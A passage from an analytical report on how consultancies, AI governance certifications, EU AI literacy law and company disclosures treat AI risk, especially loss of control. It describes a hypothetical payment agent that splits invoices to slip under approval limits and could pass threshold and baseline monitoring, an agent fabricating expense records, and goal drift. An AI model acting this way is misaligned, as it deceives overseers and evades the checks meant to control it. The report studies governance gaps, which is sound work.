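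Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI in practice* says that people often reduce AI ethics to bias, which it describes as a valid concern but only one of several. A Deloitte sales page is narrower, promising that customers will trust the client's AI not to discriminate or use their data in ways they dislike.

Three of the firms have also published guidance specifically on agents: KPMG's *AI governance for the agentic AI era* (2025), McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, and BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* by Kleppe, Mills and colleagues (2025).

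| List | Risks named | Not named | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, general guide | Bias, privacy, security, poor data, weak ownership, declining performance, threats to human life, environmental harm | Misalignment; agents that exceed their permissions | A catalogue of controls matched to each risk |
| Deloitte, six qualities | Failures of transparency, fairness, reliability, safety and security, accountability, privacy | Misalignment; intellectual property | Agree ethical priorities, then build processes and training around them |
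| PwC, six sources | Data, models, infrastructure, legal non-compliance, process integration, misuse | Misalignment; bias; intellectual property | Grade each use by risk and match the controls to the grade |
| KPMG, agents | Misalignment, overreliance, cascading failures, attacks, privacy, bias | Intellectual property | Ten controls, including a shutdown switch |
| McKinsey, agents | Errors that spread between agents, stolen privileges, forged identities, untraceable leaks, corrupted data | Intellectual property | Access limits, logs, contingency plans |
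| BCG, agents | Goal drift, hijacking, cascading failures, data leaks | Bias; intellectual property | Realistic tests, constant monitoring, plans for human takeover |

The third column shows only what a list doesn't mention by name, so a PwC consultant could still easily raise copyright under legal non-compliance. Even so, the usual criticism doesn't fit these lists well. They hardly mention intellectual property, apart from KPMG's warning that it might leak, and BCG's guidance on agents doesn't mention bias. The risks a client learns about seem to depend largely on whether it asks about AI in general or about agents.

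### From a questionnaire to a paid programme

Gartner's *AI Maturity Assessment* shows how such a list reaches a company. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, collects the client's contact details and offers a questionnaire on seven topics, including governance. The client gets a maturity score and a prioritised plan for moving "from pilots to measurable ROI" (return on investment). The plan therefore assumes that the client should use more AI.

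KPMG's *AI Trust* (2026) combines questions about a client's AI governance with advertisements for services in AI readiness, risk transformation and risk monitoring. It asks whether the client has someone responsible for AI, has policies to govern it and knows everywhere it uses AI. These are sensible questions, but the sheet also asks whether the client conducts independent evaluations "against your Trusted AI framework". Trusted AI is the name of KPMG's own framework, so a company that has never adopted it will presumably have to say no.

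Consultancies treat each "no" as a gap and offer a project to close the gaps. KPMG offers to tailor its guide to the client, map it onto the client's existing risk categories, help put the controls in place and train staff to use them. PwC's *Responsible AI* advertises a similar package that includes a risk and control matrix, a table that matches each risk to the procedures meant to contain it. After the consultants leave, employees work from the matrix, and few will ask who chose the risks in it. KPMG also sells its framework inside OneTrust, compliance software that can automate risk assessments and approvals (KPMG (2025)). A manager who wants to add a risk may then need someone to reconfigure the software.

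DiMaggio and Powell thought that consultants made organisations alike by spreading a few models among them, and BCG's proposal shows how this could work for AI risk. In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) recommend that any team with an idea for using AI fill in a short online form. Each question on the form corresponds to a potential risk, and the answers automatically send the proposal to one of four tiers:

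- **Self-service** covers common, low-risk uses, such as summarising meetings. Teams can go ahead within hours, and BCG thinks this tier could handle at least 75% of requests.
- **Trust but verify** is for familiar risks with proven remedies, such as extending an approved chatbot to a new product. Reviews take days.
- **Strategic review** sends new or serious risks to a group of specialists. BCG's example is an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans.
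- **Prohibited** uses carry more risk than the company will accept.

Using a form to sort proposals into review tiers is a reasonable way to ration attention, since reviewers who spend a week on meeting summaries have less time for payment systems. But the tier depends entirely on the form's questions. If none of them covers whether an agent could get around an approval limit, that danger can't move the proposal into a higher tier, and in the self-service tier no reviewer would be there to notice it.

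BCG's example of a prohibited use is an autonomous agent that relies on a newly adopted model and outside data and can change customers' account settings or initiate transactions without human approval. The wholesaler's agent, which pays smaller bills on its own, comes close to this. Yet KPMG gives "procure-to-pay", the process that runs from ordering goods to paying for them, as a typical job for an agent. Both firms would want to know more about the wholesaler before giving advice, but BCG would start by asking whether to allow the agent, while KPMG would start by asking how to control it and would have the wholesaler decide which payments need a human's approval.

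### Scoring the wholesaler twice

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI whose authors run a survey with McKinsey, describes the four levels of McKinsey's maturity model. At level 1 a company has developed basic responsible AI practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it has a comprehensive, proactive programme in full operation.

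The model used to cover four dimensions, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. The version in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) has five, because McKinsey added one for agents. Suppose the wholesaler has clean data, a well-kept risk register and a committee that meets every month, but only a draft AI strategy. Its sole control designed for the agent is the clerk's approval of large payments. If every dimension counts equally, its scores might be:

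| Dimension | Earlier model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 2 | 2 |
| Risk management | 3 | 3 |
| Data and technology | 3 | 3 |
| Operating model (now governance) | 3 | 3 |
| Agent governance and controls | Not scored | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.75** | **2.4** |

The same company appears in both columns but would get different advice. Its weakest area under the earlier model is strategy, so a consultant would probably propose finishing the strategy. The current model adds a single row, which is a real improvement because the consultant would start with the agent instead.

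The average can still mislead. The wholesaler's 2.4 would be slightly above the 2.3 that McKinsey reports for the roughly 500 organisations it surveyed. The finance director could truthfully tell the board that the company is more mature than most, even if nobody in accounts payable knows how to halt a payment run.

Maturity models also mostly score practices, which are easier to check than results. The earlier model's second level, for example, included risk indicators, data quality guidelines and incident response plans. A company can write an incident response plan in an afternoon, but the wholesaler would have to try its plan to learn whether it could stop an agent at two in the morning.

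### Which answers a survey allows

Survey respondents can only choose from the risks they are shown. In the first round of McKinsey's trust survey, no answer option covered AI systems that act on their own. McKinsey added "autonomous/unintended system actions" for the second round, which it ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and 44% of respondents called the risk relevant. It ranked sixth of 15, ahead of explainability and fairness, according to the chart in Stanford HAI's report. Some of those respondents would surely have chosen it a year earlier if it had been listed, but there is no way to know how many.

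McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), which reports a separate survey from the middle of that year, already included the risk as "unauthorized or unintended action". The main change between the two trust surveys was to the questionnaire, so comparing only those two might wrongly suggest that executives had suddenly discovered the problem.

The latest list, in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), again has 15 risks. It splits cybersecurity into two entries and still includes unauthorised or unintended action, but it omits misalignment and severe loss of control. An executive worried that an agent will pursue the wrong goal and one worried about a badly configured login can both tick "unauthorized or unintended action", and the results don't show which concern they had.

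Wording matters as much as the list. McKinsey's publications contain three quite different figures for how often AI goes wrong:

- 80% of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, such as access to systems without authorisation (McKinsey's guidance on agents).
- 51% of respondents whose organisations use AI have seen at least one negative consequence (McKinsey's 2025 survey).
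- 8% of organisations have had an AI incident (McKinsey's trust survey).

The surveys questioned different people, which may explain part of the spread. But "risky behaviour" can include a near miss, while the incident definition Stanford HAI gives requires actual harm, for instance to people, property or legal rights. A consultant could quote McKinsey accurately either to alarm a client or to reassure it.

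PwC's *2025 Responsible AI survey* asked 310 American business leaders to pick the biggest benefits of responsible AI from a list that included better returns on AI investment and a better customer experience. They could answer "none" or "something else", but the question gave them no way to report that responsible AI had slowed anything down. McKinsey's trust survey was fairer in this respect, since respondents could choose "slower time-to-market" as an effect.

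Fixed lists of risks are useful because they let researchers compare one year with the next. The comparison helps with risks that stay on the list but much less with new ones, and most risks involving AI agents are new.

### How agents changed the advice

In its report on the 2026 trust survey, McKinsey says that companies must now prepare for AI "doing the wrong thing" as well as "saying the wrong thing". Bain similarly observes that people used to be an important control because they read an AI system's output and decided what to do next, but for many tasks an agent acts without waiting for them. PwC acknowledges in *Unlocking value with AI agents* that existing responsible AI programmes were often not designed for such agents.

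The consultancies' examples now resemble what the AI safety researcher wrote in the wholesaler's register. Kleppe and colleagues describe an experiment by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers in which an agent had to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet. It couldn't process the receipts, so it made up plausible records, including restaurant names. BCG's consultants also warn of goal drift, in which an agent optimises for something its owners didn't intend. For instance, a hospital agent whose goal is to treat more patients might put easy cases first and leave critical ones waiting.

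McKinsey calls AI agents "digital insiders", comparing them to employees with access to a company's systems. It says they may do harm by accident, through "poor alignment", or because an attacker has compromised them. The analogy helps managers, who already know that a trusted employee can be dangerous. But none of the five new types of risk McKinsey then describes involves an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Two involve attackers, and the other three involve errors or data that pass unnoticed from one agent to another.

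KPMG is the most direct, calling misalignment "one of the key emerging risks" of agents. It defines the term as a system's actions diverging from what a person originally intended, which is broad enough to include an agent that misreads a 1 as a 7. KPMG discusses misalignment under reliability, between accountability and security, so a reader may take it for a new word for poor performance. The remedies are more specific than the definition and include limits on what an agent may do, a permanent log of its actions, a way to roll back changes, and a shutdown switch the agent can't interfere with.

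Together, KPMG's controls address every part of loss of control within a firm. McKinsey recommends access limits, records of each agent's actions and a way to terminate it, and advises companies to rehearse worst cases, including an agent that deviates from its objective. BCG's consultants concentrate on detection and on who takes over when an agent goes offline. They say less about reversing an agent's actions, although they warn that agents can make irreversible changes. On this evidence, consultancies do tell clients about loss of control within the firm.

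Some of the recommended controls would still miss the split invoices unless someone thought of the trick before choosing what to measure. KPMG suggests that an agent switch off when it crosses a threshold set in advance, but the wholesaler's agent splits invoices to stay below a threshold. BCG suggests comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline from before deployment. If the agent split invoices during the tests and nobody noticed, the baseline would make splitting look normal.

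Clients may also get the older advice. KPMG's general guide is dated 2026 but doesn't mention misalignment, which the firm had identified as a key risk of agents in July 2025. The guide cites a survey from 2024, so parts of it may have been written before agents became common. In a podcast, McKinsey says that companies "are only just starting to figure out" how to adapt their risk taxonomies to agents. A client that bought its risk matrix two years ago may well still be using it.

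None of the three guides on agents mentions severe loss of control. BCG comes closest to describing a failure beyond one company, with a scenario in which insurers' agents all react to the same economic data and set off price swings across the industry. That would be serious, but the insurers could turn the agents off. KPMG's general guide mentions threats to human life and attributes them to people exploiting or misusing AI. Deloitte acknowledges that some people foresee a "dystopia", in a sentence that begins by complaining of "pontificating and handwringing".

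### Selling both adoption and caution

Consultancies earn money when clients adopt AI and when clients worry about it, so one might expect them to exaggerate the risks they can help manage and play down those that would discourage clients from buying. Edelman and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration among personnel and legal professionals, whose journals overstated the danger of wrongful dismissal suits.

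The consultancies' second habit is to present dangers nearly always as things to manage on the way to adoption. Their lists cover a great many dangers, but the habit is easier to see in their conclusions. Kleppe and colleagues tell companies to ask whether they need an agent at all, and say that other kinds of AI can sometimes deliver 95% of the benefit with less trouble. That is good advice, and it could mean less work for BCG. But they also say that it "would be a mistake" to decide that agents aren't worth the risk. In their view, the worst effect of weak governance may be that companies lose the confidence to use agents on a large scale. McKinsey calls an agentic workforce "inevitable", and KPMG ends its paper on agents by urging readers to seize the future.

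The firms and their partners also tend to deny that safety involves a trade-off. A OneTrust director says in KPMG's brochure that clients "no longer have to choose between rapid and responsible AI adoption". McKinsey says that spending on responsible AI is "not a tax on innovation", because companies that spend at least $25 million on it have higher maturity scores and are more likely to profit from AI. This is weak evidence, because large companies spend far more on responsible AI than small ones and may be more mature and get more from AI for other reasons. McKinsey's definition of such spending has also included legal and professional services, so consultants' fees count towards it. McKinsey does acknowledge that companies can't simply "buy and install" the capabilities they need.

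A more ordinary conflict of interest arises when a firm checks its own work. KPMG offers to design a client's AI controls and to test and report on controls. KPMG notes in its guide that some services may not be permissible for companies it audits, which reflects the old worry that an auditor who also gives advice will go easy on the client. For companies KPMG doesn't audit, the guide doesn't explain how it would keep the designers and testers separate.

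Consultancies have a good reply to some of this, which is that clients pay for help with risks they can do something about. The wholesaler can cap its agent's payments but can't do much to stop a developer from building an uncontrollable system, so a consultant shouldn't bill it for a report on that subject. The timing of the warnings about agents also fits this reply, since they arrived at roughly the time clients began to use agents, but it fits equally well if consultancies were following the market rather than practical need.

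The reply works less well for the surveys. McKinsey asks executives about political stability and national security, which a wholesaler can't do much about either, so usefulness to the client can't be the only test for including a risk. Familiarity may explain more. Boards have discussed political risk for decades, and an executive can select it without having to explain it to anyone.

Reputation probably also influences what counts as a risk. Verdantix's *AI Governance Is An Opportunity* (2026), an analyst firm's account of a PwC event, reports that companies now discuss bias less as an ethical problem than as a regulatory and reputational liability. Michael Power would expect risks to gain recognition this way. Consultants came to recognize inaccuracy as a risk in the same way, because one of their own firms gave the Australian government a report with invented material. If an agent publicly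 lost a client's money, that would probably do more to make firms take the shutdown switch seriously than another page in a framework.

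## What certifications and legally required training cover

Professional certifications are easier to inspect than business school courses because the bodies that award them publish exam outlines. Associations of privacy professionals, auditors, security managers and financial risk managers have introduced AI credentials. Since February 2025, the European Union has also required companies that use AI to improve their staff's understanding of it, though it weakened that requirement in July 2026.

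### How the AIGP exam divides its questions

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) awards the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. Its other three certifications are all in privacy. IAPP's *The AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) recommends the AIGP to compliance, risk and legal staff, data scientists, and project managers. Candidates need no earlier qualification, and IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) suggests at least 30 hours of study, so a manager could prepare in a working week.

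IAPP's body of knowledge has four domains: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, governing AI development, and governing AI deployment and use. Each domain contains competencies, such as understanding how privacy law applies to AI, and each competency contains several performance indicators, the specific things a candidate should know or be able to do. IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) gives a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain and competency, but not for individual indicators.

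The exam has 100 questions, 85 of them scored, according to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. The question ranges for each competency evidently refer to those 85, since the midpoints for the 13 competencies in the 2025 edition add up to 85. A competency with 4–6 questions therefore makes up about 6% of the scored exam.

The table applies this to version 2.1 of the body of knowledge, in force since 2 February 2026. The figures in the last column are rough estimates because they assume that IAPP spreads each competency's questions evenly over its indicators, which it doesn't promise to do.

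| Topic | Place in the outline | Questions for the whole competency | Rough estimate for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing privacy law | A competency of its own | 4–6 (5–7% of the score) | 5 |
| Intellectual property law | One of four indicators | 4–6 (5–7%) | 1.25 |
| Discrimination law | One of four indicators | 4–6 (5–7%) | 1.25 |
| "Misalignment with objectives" | One example within one of four indicators | 4–6 (5–7%) | 0.4 |
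| A policy to deactivate a system | One of seven indicators | 9–11 (11–13%) | 1.4 |

One competency covers intellectual property, discrimination, consumer protection and product liability. By this count, the exam has slightly more on shutting a system down than on intellectual property, contrary to what the usual criticism of managers' training would suggest. The difference is too small to mean much, though, and the legal topics also come up elsewhere. For example, a separate competency on training data includes checking that a developer has the right to use the data it collects.

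Misalignment is much less prominent. IAPP's 2025 edition lists it as one of three examples of AI risk, next to "ethics and bias risk" and "complexity and scalability", and many candidates will probably never see a question about it. The phrase also leaves unclear whose objectives are meant. A candidate could easily take it to mean an AI project that doesn't fit the company's strategy, a common topic in management courses, so a certified manager may not know that it refers to a system that pursues the wrong goal.

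The material on deployment is more useful to a company like the wholesaler. Candidates are expected to monitor a system continuously, test it from time to time (for example by red teaming, or trying to make it misbehave), and create a policy and controls for deactivating it. These tasks cover detecting and stopping a problem, two of the three parts of control within a firm. No indicator covers the third, reversing what the system has done, although a lecturer could include it under incident management.

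The IAPP gives two examples of reasons to deactivate a system, regulatory requirements and performance issues. Neither fits the agent that splits invoices, because its performance would look excellent and no AI regulation forbids invoice splitting. The finance director would have a shutdown policy but might not recognise when to use it.

A candidate can also pass without knowing any of this, because passing depends on the total number of correct answers. IAPP reports section results only as feedback.

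### What IAPP added and dropped

The IAPP published the first body of knowledge in 2023. Cornelia Kutterer, who sat on the advisory board of the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told the organization that the body of knowledge covered evolving safety research as well as machine learning and the EU AI Act. By the time of the 2024 handbook, it had seven domains.

The 2025 revision cut these to four. According to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, it removed the history of AI, technical content unrelated to governance, laws not yet adopted, and an entire domain called "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns". The deletion of that domain is poor evidence of what IAPP thinks about loss of control, because the title could refer to unsettled questions about liability or copyright as easily as to severe risks.

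IAPP said it wanted the new focus to be on "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions", meaning the things AI governance staff deal with every day. That would almost certainly exclude severe loss of control, which staff don't deal with day to day, but it should easily include loss of control within a firm once the firm has agents. The same revision added an indicator on the features of AI that call for special governance, including autonomy, opacity, speed and scale, and another on how the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users differ.

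The changes for 2026 were smaller. IAPP extended the competency on the EU AI Act to other AI laws that have since passed, added "system" alongside "model" or replaced "model" with it where it applied, and added examples to some indicators. Agentic AI, which the 2025 edition didn't mention, was added as an example. None of the 13 competencies in the 2026 study guide names agents, and no range of exam questions is assigned to agents.

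The switch from "model" to "system" may matter more than it seems to, because examining the whole system gives a reviewer a reason to ask about the login used by the wholesaler's agent. A reviewer who examines only the language model inside it could miss the agent's excessive permissions.

Revisions also reach certificate holders slowly. IAPP typically replaces 10–15% of the questions on each version of an exam in a year. Someone who passed in 2024 can stay certified without retaking the exam by paying a fee and earning 20 continuing education credits every two years. Up to seven of those credits can come from ordinary work, such as drafting AI policies or sitting on an ethics board. A holder who never works with agents can renew without learning about them.

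### What happens in the training

What an instructor teaches can differ from the exam outline. IAPP had different groups of experts develop the exam and the training to keep the exam impartial, so even its own courses may not give a topic the same weight as the exam does. An instructor could cover "deactivate" in a minute or spend an afternoon on an example such as a payment run that won't stop, and both would match the outline.

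IAPP's advertising for the training comes much closer to the conventional list of risks than its exam does. *Protect your enterprise with trustworthy AI governance* opens with "persistent concerns about bias, data use, privacy and copyright", which is almost word for word the list that critics say managers' training teaches. Of the seven modules it describes, two are about law and one is about deployment. Like the business schools, IAPP sells its course by naming risks that buyers already know.

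The three sample questions in the 2026 study guide suggest how the exam approaches control. One asks what makes a system explainable, and another asks what an impact assessment is for. The third asks which measurements a company should track once a model is in use. Its options are data drift (a change in the data the model receives), data quality, historical training data, internal training processes, and speed and computing load. None of these is a record of what the system did, so a candidate could answer perfectly and still set up monitoring that missed the split invoices, unless the smaller bills happened to show up as drift. Three questions are a tiny sample, though, and IAPP presumably chose easy ones.

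The exam is entirely multiple choice, although the handbook says about 30% of the questions relate to case studies. That format can test whether candidates know that a company needs a shutdown procedure, but not whether they would recognise when to use one.

### Credentials for auditors, risk managers and directors

Other professions divide the subject differently. ISACA, an association best known for certifying IT auditors, launched two advanced AI credentials in 2025. The exam for auditors is 46% AI operations, 33% governance and risk, and 21% auditing tools and techniques. The exam for security managers is 38% technologies and controls, 31% risk management, and 31% running a governance programme. Candidates must already hold a suitable audit or security qualification, so most already have a settled idea of what a control is.

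That may be an advantage. Under operations, auditors study how to supervise and test AI systems and respond to incidents. They already look for split bills, so they hardly need the word "misalignment" to catch an agent splitting them. The security credential presumably suits the security officer's part of the wholesaler's register better.

The Global Association of Risk Professionals, whose members work largely in finance, offers a Risk and AI certificate with five modules: an introduction to AI and its risks, tools and techniques, risks and risk factors, responsible and ethical AI, and the governance of data and models. Banks had teams to check their statistical models long before chatbots existed, and the last module extends that work to AI. Independent checking carries over well, but banks developed it for models that produce a number for somebody to use, such as a credit score. An AI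 agent that acts on its own output also needs limits on its actions.

Material for company directors tends to focus on who is responsible rather than list risks. The Australian Institute of Company Directors published a guide to AI governance in 2024 with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Its eight elements include roles and responsibilities, skills and culture, and monitoring and reporting. A director who followed the guide would know whom to question about the wholesaler's agent, but would need someone else to suggest asking whether it splits bills.

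### The standards behind the exams

Several of these courses draw on the same two documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, which is close to the usual corporate definition of responsible AI.

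The detailed text goes further than that list. Under "manage", NIST asks organisations to have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and to make sure people know whose job this is. An agent that splits invoices would fit that description but might not fit IAPP's examples. The 2025 AIGP outline requires candidates to know the framework down to its subcategories, so a conscientious one should come across this passage. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the European policy institute Interface, notes that on training, NIST asks only that staff learn about risk in a way relevant to their duties.

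ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to run its AI. Interface highlights the standard's emphasis on competence, documentation and continual improvement. An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data, impact assessment, the life cycle of a system and relations with suppliers. Under the standard, a company must assess its own risks rather than work from a ready-made list, choose controls and explain its choice.

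An auditor who certifies a company against the standard therefore mainly checks whether it has a sound process and follows it. Courses for auditors have the same focus. The five-day programme for lead auditors from PECB, a Canadian training and certification company, spends its first day on the standard, the next three on preparing, conducting and closing an audit, and the last on an exam. Graduates should be good at checking whether the wholesaler reviews its risk register every quarter. If the register leaves out an agent that evades its limits, a good auditor may still ask why, but the course mostly teaches auditing, not how agents behave.

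### What European law requires staff to know

Article 4 of the EU AI Act legally requires nearly every organisation that develops or uses AI to provide training or something like it. Interface calls the EU the first jurisdiction to impose such a duty across the whole economy. The British government, by comparison, is working with companies such as Google and Microsoft to train 10 million workers by 2030 through short courses that award a digital badge. An American executive order promotes AI literacy through schools and apprenticeships, but employers don't have to take part.

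The European Union's AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. That could include almost any knowledge about AI. The original text of *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", sufficient literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Organisations had to consider what those people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect.

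In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this duty from companies and give itself and the member states the job of promoting AI literacy instead. It told the Council that it could hardly make Article 4 more specific, because the right measures depend on an organisation's size, sector and risks. Parliament and the Council agreed on a compromise, which Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

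The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has applied since 27 July 2026. It still obliges companies to act, but they must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The recital (the part of a law that gives its reasons) cites the burden on smaller companies. It also says that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", which doesn't obviously support relaxing the obligation.

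Complying with Article 4 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an exam or a certificate. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the European Commission's advice that an internal record of training or other guidance is enough. Employers don't have to measure what staff know either, according to *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. It dates enforcement, which is the job of national market surveillance authorities, from 3 August 2026. Before the amendment, the Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might often be insufficient.

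The law requires companies to teach something about risk but doesn't specify which risks. The requirement may become more specific, because the amended article directs the Commission to publish practical examples and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member states' representatives, to recommend common objectives. For now, training providers have to choose the risks themselves, and many will turn to the rest of the Act.

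The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits some uses, sets strict conditions for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, requires transparency for certain others, such as chatbots, and largely leaves the rest alone. One condition for high-risk systems is human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it, and the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

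Interface's proposal shows what happens when someone builds a syllabus on these categories. It has three cumulative tiers:

- Everyone in the organisation should know which AI systems it uses, whom to tell about a problem, and the main risks, "including fabricated outputs, bias, data exposure and privacy".
- People whose jobs require AI should also learn how their systems fail, how to check the output, what the law says about disclosure and copyright, and when to escalate.
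- People who operate or oversee high-risk systems should be able to recognise malfunction and drift, detect bias, and know when and how to intervene or override.

This is a sensible design, meant to match training to a system's consequences, but it includes the ability to override only in the third tier. If the wholesaler opened a branch in Dublin, its accounts payable agent would probably not count as high-risk, since paying suppliers isn't one of the uses the Act singles out. The clerk would learn to check outputs and escalate problems, but nobody would have to learn how to halt a payment run. The Act's categories are based on the harm a use may do to people's health, safety and rights, so they are a poor guide to which systems a company could lose control of.

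Severe loss of control does appear in the Act, in the part about the most capable general-purpose models. The recitals include unintended problems of control among the dangers these models may pose. The resulting duties fall on developers, so a course on deployers' duties under the Act can omit the subject and still be accurate.

### Professional habit or legal demand

Certifications may cover what they do because each profession teaches the risks it already knows. IAPP's AIGP certification provides direct evidence of this. When its body of knowledge came out, Brenda Leong, the executive editor of the AIGP curriculum, said companies were asking privacy staff to lead their AI work. She thought AI's risks had enough in common with privacy to make privacy "a really sufficient place to start". Many of the people who helped with the curriculum were volunteers from IAPP's own membership. The 2026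 study guide still includes an instruction for AIGP holders to keep up their "continuing privacy education".

The number of questions fits this explanation less well, since existing privacy law gets about 5 of the 85 scored questions, fewer than a body of privacy professionals might have given it. IAPP also consulted people from ethics, academia and computer science, which may explain why misalignment was included. The profession's influence is easier to see in the methods. Candidates must be able to carry out or review an impact assessment for both development and deployment, and privacy officers have done such assessments for years. ISACA's credentials similarly apply audit and security methods to AI.

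The other explanation is that certification bodies teach what the law requires. Laws, standards and frameworks accounted for about a quarter of the scored questions in the 2025 outline. The revisions also follow legislation closely. In 2025 IAPP removed laws that nobody had adopted, and in 2026 it added further AI laws after they had passed. If IAPP keeps to this pattern, the next edition will have to cover the EU's July amendments, which ban AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments also let organisations process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in a wider range of systems, so instructors would have even more law to teach about bias.

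No law requires people to take IAPP's exam, and the EU has just made its own training requirement easier to satisfy, so legal demand can't explain why people take it. Legal demand also doesn't explain why IAPP expects candidates to prepare for shutting down any AI system, since European law requires a means of interruption only for high-risk ones. NIST's voluntary framework has recommended this preparation since 2023.

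The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the exam. The law seems to determine which topics the exam covers, while the profession decides what a certified person does about them, usually assess, document and write a policy. If so, the exam will add a block of questions on AI agents soon after legislators write rules about them, and those questions will be about paperwork. Auditors or security staff, who already rehearse for fraud and break-ins, are more likely to introduce practical exercises in stopping an agent.

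## Which AI risks executives and companies name

Syllabuses and exam outlines show what managers may have been taught about AI risk. Researchers can learn which risks they go on to name by reading what companies publish or by surveying executives. Company documents mention discrimination more often than any other AI risk, while surveyed executives tend to pick inaccuracy and cybersecurity.

### What the largest companies publish

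The most thorough evidence comes from Saeri and colleagues, who coded 539 documents from 200 companies against the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The documents included an annual report from every company, and the rest were mostly sustainability reports, corporate policies and statements of AI principles.

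The researchers searched this material for 165 terms, from "AI" to "reward hacking", and found 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2, a language model, labeled each passage with the risk it acknowledged, if any. On a sample of 500 passages, its labels generally matched human coders' labels better than the coders' labels matched one another. This is partly because the task was hard, and some pairs of coders agreed only moderately. A person then reviewed the evidence for each company and each risk and made the final decision. Borderline cases could easily have gone the other way, but 41 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, a gap too large for those cases to explain.

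Thirty-two of those 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval, 54% to 70%). After discrimination, the risks that the top 100 acknowledged most often were the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks (35 companies), fraud and scams (29), loss of privacy (26), and the devaluation of human creativity, including copyright issues (25).

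This group has 100 companies, so the percentages are also counts, and they add up to 292 acknowledgements. Sorting these acknowledgements into broader categories gives a rough test of the claim that managers see AI risk as bias, privacy and intellectual property.

| Group | Categories | Acknowledgements | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, privacy and intellectual property | Discrimination; unequal performance; loss of privacy; devaluation of human creativity | 96 | 33% |
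| Attacks and fraud | Weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams; AI security vulnerabilities | 79 | 27% |
| Inaccuracy | False information; capability and robustness | 34 | 12% |
| Closest to loss of control | Dangerous capabilities; loss of human agency; misalignment; multi-agent risks | 11 | 4% |
| Everything else | Transparency, environmental harm, disinformation and eight others | 72 | 25% |

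Bias, privacy and intellectual property form the largest group but make up only a third of the total, and that share is slightly overstated because the creativity category covers more than copyright. Companies say little about loss of control, as critics usually point out, but they say a lot about crime, which those critics overlook. Companies are more than twice as likely to mention criminals who use AI as to mention weaknesses in AI systems that criminals could exploit. This would worry the wholesaler's security officer, because an invoice with hidden instructions exploits a weakness in the company's own agent.

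Ninety-six of the 100 companies deploy AI, so the figures for deployers are almost the same as for all 100, with 43% acknowledging discrimination and 2% misalignment. But 12 of the 96 also build general-purpose AI, and companies that build it write far more about its risks. Of the other 84 deployers, 30 (36%) acknowledged discrimination and none acknowledged misalignment.

The two companies that did were Alphabet and IBM. In its 2024 framework for its most capable models, Alphabet notes that it may need further measures against systems that act adversarially towards people. IBM warns that an agent might apply a learned goal in the wrong situation or use deception to reach it. IBM's list of misaligned actions also includes people using an agent outside its intended purpose, so it uses the word about as broadly as KPMG does.

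A few companies describe loss of control within the firm without calling it that. Salesforce warns that its AI might send emails that no sales manager has reviewed or approved. PNC, an American bank, points out that people are sometimes better than automated tools at spotting bad data. Palantir observes that human supervisors of self-driving cars can make an emergency worse, because nobody can stay ready to intervene after a long period of inactivity. A clerk who has just approved hundreds of correct payments has the same difficulty staying alert.

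The researchers coded these three statements under loss of human agency, capability and robustness, and overreliance, so the figure for misalignment leaves out some companies that have thought about supervising AI. It probably doesn't leave out many, since only four of the top 100 acknowledged loss of human agency and six acknowledged overreliance.

The risks companies acknowledge also vary by industry. Information companies, such as software and telecoms firms, acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, banks and insurers 2.9, and a group that includes oil, food and heavy industry 0.6. Fraud was the risk banks and insurers mentioned most often, but only one more company mentioned it than mentioned discrimination. Seven of the 11 drug and chemical companies acknowledged discrimination and five a lack of transparency, but none mentioned fraud or cyberattacks. This is more variation than one would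 expect if managers simply repeated a list they had learned at business school, but different industries hire people with different professional backgrounds, so training could still account for some of it.

### What the documents leave out

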